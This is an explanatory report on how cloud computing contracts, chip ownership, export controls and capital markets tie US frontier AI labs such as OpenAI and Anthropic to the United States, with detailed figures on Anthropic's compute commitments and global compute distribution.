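# How Cloud Contracts and US Capital Markets Tie Frontier AI Labs to the United States

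## Frontier labs and the ways a company can be tied to a country

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. The work costs so much that few companies attempt it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, put the price of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten frontier labs in the United States. The largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI. Each is American or has an American parent, so Congress could in principle put safety rules on most of the world's leading AI developers with a single law.

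The value of strict US safety rules depends partly on whether frontier labs would stay in the country and obey them. Regulatory arbitrage means moving a company or an activity to a place with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a list posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the open question of whether a US lab could move to "China" to evade US regulation, using "China" broadly enough to include Canada.

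Safety rules are only one reason a lab might want to leave the United States. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also lists democratic backsliding and the use of government power against a company as possible motives. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes a recent case of government pressure. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, despite the Pentagon's threat to either invoke the Defense Production Act, which could let it commandeer the model, or label the company a supply chain risk, which could stop major defence contractors from using its products.

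### What a lab's location consists of

A lab's "location" consists of several separate facts: where it is incorporated, where its staff work, where the chips that train and run its models are, where its model weights are stored, who owns it, and where its shares trade. Most of these can change while the others stay the same.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, shows several ties to the United States. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with executive offices in San Francisco, and it has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Reincorporating in Dublin would change one line of that page, but the engineers and the courts with power over them would still be in California.

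Ownership includes at least two things, a share of the profits and a share of the votes, and these can go to different people. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. A trust with no economic stake generally elects most of the board. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. A foreign fund could therefore own a large stake in a lab structured like this and have almost no say in its direction.

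*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) defines compute as the computational power and infrastructure required to train and run AI models, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Who owns the chips, who uses them and where they are located are separate questions. For example, one of Anthropic's main sources of compute is a campus in Indiana where Amazon had installed roughly 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic is probably the only significant user. The user can also be in a different country from the chips. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese organisations could rent, over the internet, the same American chips that export controls barred them from buying.

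Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most portable item on the list because they are a file. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. But this portability matters less than one might expect, because the file has little commercial use without a great deal of hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic rely on hardware that others own. Both companies also sell access to their models through services that cloud companies host, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over the machines involved.

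"Leaving" the United States can mean a full departure or a partial move. In a full departure, a lab would move its legal home, leadership, compute, weights and money out of the country. In a partial move, it would place some staff, data centres, subsidiaries or shares abroad but remain an American company. Partial moves are ordinary business, and US cloud companies commonly build data centres in other countries. Redwood Research's essay is about full departures, in which a company goes abroad to free itself from US government leverage. To do that, the company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property together.

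### Cost, prohibition and reach

A tie is anything that makes it costly, illegal or pointless for a lab to go. The distinction matters because the remedies differ.

Some ties hold purely because breaking them is expensive. A lab that abandoned its American data centres would have to rebuild its computing capacity elsewhere while its rivals went on using theirs. Redwood Research judges that a company doing this would lose its competitive position unless it were already extremely far ahead. This kind of tie holds without any government action, but because it depends on expense, a rich enough host country could pay to loosen it.

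A government can also forbid the move. Under US export controls, taking a listed AI chip out of the country counts as an export even if its owner doesn't change, so the executive branch could block a lab from shipping its own hardware abroad. In June 2026 the US government also used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The restrictions concerned who could use the models, and no one was trying to relocate, but the episode suggests that officials are willing to treat a model as something the law can keep from crossing a border. A foreign subsidy would not overcome such a prohibition, though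 a change in White House policy might lift it.

The US government would still have leverage over a lab that moved abroad. It could press chip manufacturers to stop supplying the lab by threatening the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. It could put similar pressure on international banks, since nearly all the large ones want to do business in the United States. The lab would also still have to comply with an American safety law if Congress wrote it to cover any model sold to American customers, wherever the developer had its offices.

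One arrangement can tie a lab to a country in more than one way. If a lab that rents data centres from Amazon moved its headquarters to Toronto and kept renting them, it would avoid most of the cost of rebuilding. This would be the cheapest way for it to leave, but it would also change the least, because US officials could still give orders to Amazon. Egan and Heim note that cloud access suits regulators well because a provider can restrict or cut off a customer's remote access at any stage, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

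### How the independent labs came to rent

OpenAI and Anthropic could not realistically have started out owning large data centres. Egan and Heim reported that the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023, far faster than chips became cheaper. That made it impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own facilities. The hyperscalers were the companies that already had large data centres and the cash to fill them with new chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the term for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. For labs that need to rent, it is more useful to limit the term to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest cloud companies.

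Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. It also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but the two companies ended that exclusivity in 2025 while keeping much of the rest of their agreement, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have all invested in it, sell it compute and buy its products.

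The labs remained dependent in this way as they succeeded, because their needs grew along with their revenue. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That last figure is enough electricity for roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Newer chips also do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's actual computing power rose about seventeenfold in those two years. A company whose power use triples every year takes capacity wherever it already exists.

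xAI is the counterexample. It built for itself, and until SpaceX acquired it, it was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used, although outside investors had a share in some of its data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* makes that observation about a company that no longer stands alone. Since the merger in February 2026, every American lab in the top five that has its own chips to train on sits inside a much larger corporation.

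### Which labs depend on whom

Epoch AI gives its estimates in "H100-equivalents" so that different chips can be compared. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
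| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The intervals are wide because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between their labs and everything else they run, and because the figure for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The ownership column is much more certain. Epoch AI wrote that, as of September 2026, cloud partners owned virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic used.

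It is somewhat unclear whether OpenAI is moving toward renting or building its data centres. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease on a very large campus in Ohio. Before the signing, Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described the deal as sealing a "pivot from building to renting compute". But OpenAI also has a project in Georgia that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, calls the first site OpenAI designed and led itself. SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese group SoftBank, will own and operate the Ohio campus, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Although the landlord has a foreign parent, the chips will be subject to US law because the building is in Ohio. The same would be true in Georgia if OpenAI owned the site outright. It would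 have no landlord there, but it would still need the US government's permission to export the hardware.

Anthropic's position in late 2026 is much the same. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, state that the cloud providers own the data centres and chips on which its models run. Anthropic wants more independence from these providers because they are also its competitors and might put their own needs first. It has spent years on software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes as essentially standing up its own data centres. However, outside partners will secure the sites and power and manage the facilities, and Anthropic will lease the compute from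 them for five years. Both efforts reduce its dependence on any one supplier, but switching from one American supplier to another does not reduce its dependence on the United States.

Google and Meta train mostly on their own hardware, though Meta also rents some from Google and CoreWeave, and Google has more recently rented some from SpaceX. Their labs are therefore tied to the United States mainly through their parent companies rather than through outside cloud providers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its Californian owner controls its budget and chips. For either lab to fully leave the United States, its parent would have to move abroad or give up ownership of the lab.

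SpaceX now both owns AI compute and rents it to other AI companies. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, traces the rental business to the weeks before June 2026, when Anthropic was so short of capacity that it counted peak-hour usage more heavily against its subscribers' limits. By late November, SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. A lab that set out to own its compute has thus become another American supplier on which a rival depends.

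Chinese labs are mostly outside this system. They have no American parent, and most of the chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, which Froman notes has built its own parallel digital ecosystem. But Chinese companies have bought Nvidia and AMD chips designed to stay within US export limits, alongside Huawei's, and they can rent cloud capacity in other countries. Chinese labs still show that a developer can work near the frontier without American cloud providers or shareholders, though this took a state with its own chip and cloud industries. Few other countries could offer a departing lab anything similar. Froman's rough figures from February 2026 put about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves about 10% for a lab that wants to leave the United States but won't move to China.

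## Cloud contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

A lab that found chips outside the United States and China would still owe money to American cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts with these companies for computing capacity into the 2030s, and Anthropic must pay Microsoft, Amazon and Google a fixed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic would face an enormous bill if it broke these contracts to go abroad. It might owe nothing extra if it kept them, but it would still depend on companies that have to obey US officials.

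### How a lab and a cloud company trade money for compute

The deal that Amazon and Anthropic signed in April 2026 is a typical exchange. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, with an option to add up to $20 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic later gave investors a lower figure for the additional money, up to $15 billion, which Amazon will provide in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more until December 2030, subject to conditions about revenue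 and Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties.

When a lab commits to spending, the cloud company adds the commitment to its backlog, the value of signed orders it has not yet delivered. It can then use the backlog to justify to its shareholders the purchase of land, power and chips. The commitment has to be firm because few other customers could fill such a large site, and AI chips lose value as newer ones appear. So the lab accepts a minimum commitment, which it must pay over the contract's life even if it leaves the machines idle. One way to enforce this is a "true-up" payment, in which a lab that committed to $10 billion but used only $7 billion would pay the remaining $3 billion.

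Labs accept these terms partly because flexible capacity is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, and told investors that this compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave this spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations as the two reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A lab that avoided long contracts to stay mobile would pay the higher price for all its compute, while its rivals would pay it only for capacity beyond their long contracts.

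The cloud company's investment comes back to it as revenue, so people often call these deals circular, but in Anthropic's case the investment covers only a small part of the bill. If Amazon invests the full $20 billion under the April agreement, that will equal about 18% of the minimum Anthropic owes it. Google's full $30 billion would equal about a quarter of the minimum Anthropic owes Google. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors.

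The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied three earlier partnerships of this kind: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), describes the typical terms. The cloud companies received equity and rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive provider. The labs had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The partners also shared intellectual property and confidential business information.

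FTC staff worried that such terms would make it harder for a lab to change cloud providers, for both contractual and technical reasons. They were concerned about competition between cloud companies, but the same obstacles would apply to a lab that wanted to move to a foreign provider. Their study predates all the contracts described below. Since then, the labs have negotiated an end to much of the exclusivity but have promised to spend far more.

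### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's obligations are the easiest to examine because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. It updated the minimums for all three suppliers when it amended its registration statement on 2 November 2026. The table draws on *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which calculated the yearly averages by spreading each minimum evenly over its term.

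| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Signed | When Anthropic can cancel | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | March 2026, with amendments through October | Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 | Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it | $11.0 billion |
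| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | November 2025 | The same for Microsoft, and also for any block of capacity Microsoft has not delivered | $6.7 billion |

The total is $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It owes Microsoft the minimum regardless of use. Zinner notes that using less capacity than expected doesn't release the company from any of the three agreements. Moving abroad to avoid a safety law presumably wouldn't release it either.

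Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual pace of about $68 billion. The three minimums would take half of that, but they are lower than what Anthropic already spends. Its compute and infrastructure bill across all suppliers was $9.86 billion in the same quarter, or about $39 billion a year. As long as the company keeps growing where it is, it will probably need at least as much compute as the minimums require. They would constrain it mainly if demand fell or if it tried to leave.

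Payments will probably start below these averages and rise as the suppliers finish their data centres. Revenue is changing even faster. In the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic took in $1.38 billion, and at that pace the same $34 billion a year would have been about six times its annual revenue. If revenue doubled again from its 2026 level, the minimums would equal about a quarter of it.

### Why the published totals disagree

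The $276 billion is much smaller than the totals in most headlines, which range from roughly $500 billion to $900 billion. The totals differ partly because Anthropic was still signing contracts and partly because people counted different things. In September 2026, before Anthropic filed publicly, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up deals from the previous year or so. Forlini counted up to $567 billion on 26 October, the day of the first filing. Three days later, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put the chip contracts at $800 billion. Journalists had to calculate the total themselves because Anthropic left it blank in its own table of obligations.

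They could have reached such different answers by counting different commitments. The first filing gave a slightly lower minimum for Google, $114.5 billion, so the three cloud minimums totaled $269.4 billion. Adding $161.2 billion of equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom brings the total to about $431 billion. Adding up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's capacity brings it to $551 billion, although either side can cancel those agreements on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, depending on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. Including that estimate brings the total to around $700 billion.

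In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic reported signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, substantially all for compute and infrastructure. This total excluded the estimate for 2028 to 2031. By the amendment of 10 November, the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September and about half of the total due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These totals help in judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but the $276 billion is the relevant figure for judging what it would cost to leave the three clouds.

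Outsiders can only partly check these numbers against the suppliers' own accounts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator that year. It counted eighteen relationships and found only four in which each company named the other: those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data centre company Nscale. Google and Microsoft are not among the four, so the evidence for their minimums comes essentially from Anthropic. But Anthropic faces legal liability for false statements in a prospectus, and it has little reason to exaggerate to prospective investors how much it owes.

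### What walking away would cost

If Anthropic had stopped using all three clouds at the end of November 2026, after spending at the average rate, it would have covered about $11 billion of Google's minimum, $6 billion of Amazon's and less than $1 billion of Microsoft's. It would still owe about $258 billion. It could cancel whatever Microsoft had not yet delivered, but even if that were the entire Microsoft contract, it would still owe Google and Amazon about $214 billion.

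At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover nearly two years of the payments due under all its commitments. But that is only about half of what it would owe if it left the three cloud providers, and it would have to buy replacement compute at the same time. A country that wanted to attract Anthropic by paying off these suppliers would have to spend over $200 billion before providing any chips.

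The real cost could be lower, because the debt would normally fall due over seven to ten years, and a payment due in 2035 is less of a burden than one due today. But lenders and suppliers often reserve the right to demand full payment immediately after a default, and Anthropic has not published the contracts that would show whether its suppliers have that right.

The suppliers might also agree to take less, depending on the market for AI chips. If compute were scarce, Amazon could rent Anthropic's share to someone else, perhaps at a higher price, and might accept a small payment to release Anthropic from the contract. If there were a glut, Amazon would have good reason to insist on full payment. US courts have tended to enforce similar "take-or-pay" clauses in natural gas contracts, on the view that the buyer can either take the gas or pay for it anyway, so the seller doesn't have to show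 that it tried to find another buyer. A lab could therefore get out of its contracts most cheaply during a shortage, when it would also have the most trouble finding chips elsewhere.

### How OpenAI moved beyond a single cloud

OpenAI's history suggests that the parties can rewrite these contracts long before they expire. Microsoft was at first OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Azure remained the only cloud through which OpenAI could offer its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

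Within days OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon for capacity based on Nvidia chips. In February 2026 the two companies expanded it by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI promised to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, most of it subject to conditions. Amazon made the same exchange of investment for spending with Anthropic two months later.

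Amazon also wanted to sell OpenAI's models, which was difficult while Microsoft had exclusive rights. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in April 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now serve customers through any cloud, though it must still release products on Azure first unless Microsoft can't or won't support them. The announced terms don't limit OpenAI to American clouds, so it could in principle sell through a European or Gulf provider.

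When OpenAI became free to choose other suppliers, it signed its largest new cloud contracts with another American company. It needed enormous capacity quickly, and few foreign clouds could have provided it.

Microsoft's licence would also limit what OpenAI could achieve by leaving. If OpenAI moved to another country in 2028, Microsoft would keep the right to use its models and products in the United States for another four years. OpenAI could take its employees and future plans abroad, but it could not withdraw its existing technology from Microsoft, which is under US jurisdiction, without breaking the agreement. This might make a US government less anxious about the departure. It would also make the departure less useful to the host country, because Microsoft could already use the lab's work.

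### Moving work between Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips

Even a lab with no contracts would have trouble changing suppliers, because Amazon and Google have designed their own AI chips. In principle any of these chips can run a trained model, but making it run fast is difficult because each company's chips use different software. Nvidia's chips run programs written for its CUDA platform. Programmers usually reach Google's TPUs through XLA, a compiler that turns general instructions into instructions for the chip, and Amazon provides its Neuron tools for its Trainium chips.

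To get good performance, engineers write small programs called kernels for the operations a model repeats most often, and they have to rewrite or at least retune these for each type of chip. A large model must also be split across several chips, and engineers have to work out the split again for each type because the memory per chip and the connections between chips differ. They also have to check that the model's answers are still as good, because chips and their compilers can round numbers differently.

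That last step can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic described one example in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), after users complained that Claude's answers had worsened. One cause was a bug in the TPU compiler that could make the model overlook the most likely next word. It appeared only under some settings, and Anthropic's ordinary tests missed it. Other bugs affected different hardware to different degrees, which made the problem more confusing to diagnose.

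Anthropic has gone further than most in overcoming these differences. Its software already spreads work across four companies' chips, and the company tells investors that it manages all of them as "a single, fungible pool", according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. "Fungible" here means that Anthropic can send a job to whichever suitable chips are free. Anthropic still pays for switching, but it spreads the cost over time by employing people to keep several versions of its software working, which avoids a large expense when it needs to move.

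Amazon mostly keeps its Trainium chips in its own data centres, so work that runs only on Trainium effectively needs Amazon. Nvidia's chips are available from many companies in many countries, so a foreign host would most likely offer those, and Anthropic already knows how to use them. A lab that had built everything around Trainium would find it much harder to move to a foreign host.

Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing reports that most of it paid for research and development, and that less than a third is estimated to have gone on serving customers. Research can be run far from customers because none of them are waiting for a response. But large training runs need many chips with very fast connections between them, which a lab can't assemble from spare capacity scattered across several countries.

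Anthropic's engineers can make leaving technically easier, but the company would still owe Google and Amazon about $214 billion in minimum payments even if Claude ran equally well on Nvidia chips abroad.

### Supplier, investor, rival and customer

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. They also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and Anthropic pays them fees on nearly half of its sales. Anthropic called Claude the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms when it announced a funding round earlier in 2026, and it described Amazon's cloud as its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

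Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are mostly non-voting, which limits their influence. Anthropic's agreements also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although Zinner notes that each company can waive its own cap. Most of their influence comes from their other dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, for example, holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. When the loans fall due, it can choose to collect by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private investments, points out that a reduced commitment from either Amazon or Google would affect both Anthropic's revenue and its ownership.

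A lab that left its cloud providers altogether would have to replace a supplier, a large customer and one of its main ways of reaching other customers, possibly all at once. But most of these relationships don't depend on the lab being American. Amazon and Microsoft already sell models from Mistral, a French developer, on their platforms. If Anthropic became a Canadian company and continued to rent from Amazon, Amazon would have no obvious commercial reason to stop selling Claude.

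The cloud companies also depend on the labs. Amazon reported a cloud backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of it. OpenAI's contracts with Amazon were announced at a combined $138 billion, which would be another 24%. These percentages are rough because work leaves the backlog as Amazon delivers it, but the two labs appear to account for roughly two-fifths of the backlog. Microsoft was even more exposed to a single lab. It told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog.

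A large order doesn't guarantee payment, though. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn pointed out, while Anthropic remains liable for the capacity it ordered to serve them. If Anthropic ran out of money, Amazon would have a legal claim and many unused chips. It would also lose money on its investment in Anthropic, on which it recorded a gain of $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

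This gives the cloud companies good reason to stop a lab from leaving them, and almost as much reason to keep it happy. They could lower prices, let the lab pay later or let it use more of their data centres abroad. They could also lobby in Washington against a law that was driving the lab away, and might do so even if its threat to leave the country was not very credible.

### Whether the contracts tie a lab to the United States

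All these debts are to particular companies. Anthropic owes money to Amazon, and nothing in the terms it has disclosed suggests that it would owe more if it moved its head office abroad. A few clauses common in large commercial agreements would determine whether the contracts also restrict where it can move.

A location clause could specify which data centres the minimum pays for. Anthropic could gradually shift its work to Canada or Germany and still satisfy the contract if it may spend the minimum in any country where Amazon operates, but not if the money is for specific American sites. An assignment clause would determine whether Anthropic needed the supplier's permission to transfer the contract to a new foreign parent company. A change-of-control clause might let the supplier cancel, or demand payment, if someone else took over the lab. A clause on export law could let the supplier suspend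 service whenever US rules required it.

Anthropic hasn't made its cloud hosting contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft public. The 33 exhibits attached to its first filing, listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease and two office leases, but none of the hosting contracts. Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including the capacity amounts that trigger Amazon's investments and the revenue targets tied to Google's.

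Amazon's standard customer agreement gives some idea of what the missing terms might be. Customers may not transfer the agreement without Amazon's consent, and both sides must comply with export and sanctions laws. Anthropic will have negotiated its own terms, so the standard agreement is weak evidence about whether Anthropic can transfer its contract. It is better evidence about export compliance, because Amazon has to follow US export rules whatever it promises a customer.

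If Anthropic's terms are similar, it would need Amazon's permission to move its legal home to Toronto. Amazon would probably agree, because it would keep the same customer, using the same machines and paying the same amount. Under such a contract, Anthropic could change its legal home fairly easily, but switching to a different supplier would be extremely expensive.

Anthropic's minimum commitments give it a reason to keep suppliers that US officials can give orders to, until 2033 for Google and Microsoft and until 2036 for Amazon. This is convenient for the US government, because a lab trying to escape a safety law would have to replace these suppliers with ones that the government couldn't command, and pay the new suppliers while still owing money to the old ones.

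## Computing capacity from other suppliers and other countries

A supplier that US officials can't command is hard to find. A data centre in Norway may belong to an American company, and one owned by a Norwegian company will probably run on American chips. Either connection gives the US government some leverage over a lab that rents the data centre.

### Location, ownership and chips

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three levels of a country's control over its AI compute: how much compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examine nine large public cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market.

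According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these companies had AI chips in 132 of their 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres. Those 132 regions were spread across 33 countries, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI compute operated by a domestic company. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so few of those European countries would be likely to pass a test that also covered who supplied the chips. The survey leaves out smaller local clouds, so it understates how much AI compute some countries have. This matters less for a frontier lab, which couldn't rent gigawatts of capacity from a small local cloud.

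A computing site in southern Norway is subject to both Norwegian and US rules. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has run about 20,000 Nvidia chips there since July 2025, according to a copy of Epoch AI's site data that Globaia (2026) published. If a lab moved to Oslo and rented this site, Norwegian law would apply to the building, but US officials could still give orders to CoreWeave and US export rules would still cover the chips.

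Ownership matters because some laws apply to a company wherever its machines are. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* explains that the US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data they control even if they store it abroad, and that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to help state intelligence abroad.

Measured by value, American companies run a large share of the data centres outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information and covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 other countries, worth $360 billion in total. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses.

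These percentages are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest announcements in the Gulf. They also couldn't identify an operator for a quarter of the AI investment, so the true American share could be well above 56%.

### How much compute is in each country

The split that Froman used in February 2026, with 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, was already almost a year old, and it is now well over a year and a half old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same US and Chinese figures for March 2025. Epoch AI published nearly identical shares for May 2025 from its database of GPU clusters.

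The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022 and reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If growth has continued at close to that pace, most of the AI chips now running went into service after the survey. The American share could have risen or fallen by several percentage points since then without anyone having measured the change properly.

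China's share is the least certain. In the same dataset, it appeared to double from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 before falling, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* leaves open whether that trend was real or a result of missing data. Froman thinks the 15% figure probably understates China's capacity. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, counts chips by owner and puts China at about 11% measured in gigawatts and 5% in H100-equivalents.

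The gap between those last two numbers comes from the hardware. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in northern China, has 169 megawatts of capacity and about 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export limits. Together, the chips provide about 32,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's site in Norway has a quarter of the power but about 51,000 H100-equivalents. Computing performance is the better measure for a lab that wants to train a model, but most announcements of new projects give only the power.

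The United States has a smaller lead in other counts because they measure different things. Synergy Research Group estimates that 54% of worldwide compute capacity is in the United States, a figure cited by Richardson and colleagues. In the survey of nine cloud companies, only 26 of the 132 regions with AI chips were American, but the survey counted a region with a few thousand chips the same as one with half a million.

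If 10% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents were still outside the United States and China, that would be about 1.7 million, roughly what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. So a lab of OpenAI's size would have needed all of that capacity, including the chips that American companies own and those that other customers were already using.

The size of individual sites also matters for large training runs. The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI has found are all in the United States, led by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 megawatts and Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic at 1,037. Epoch AI knows less about other countries, and could be missing large sites, particularly in China. Its *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. But a gigawatt campus is visible from space, so it would be surprising if several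 were operating unnoticed in allied countries.

### American suppliers outside the three big clouds

A lab that only wants to depend less on Microsoft, Amazon and Google has good options. Anthropic signed a series of agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, using Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. If Anthropic used all of it, the cost would average about $33 billion a year, twice the average annual minimum it owes Google. Either side will be able to cancel at short notice, so Anthropic gets large capacity without payment commitments lasting into the 2030s, which the big clouds don't offer.

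OpenAI has turned mainly to Oracle, an American software company that now also rents out AI chips on a large scale. Oracle is the cloud provider in Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres that also involves SoftBank. *OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) found construction under way at all seven US sites and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026. By late 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene was 0.8 gigawatts. OpenAI could use Stargate to move much of its work from Microsoft to Oracle, but all of that work would still run in the United States.

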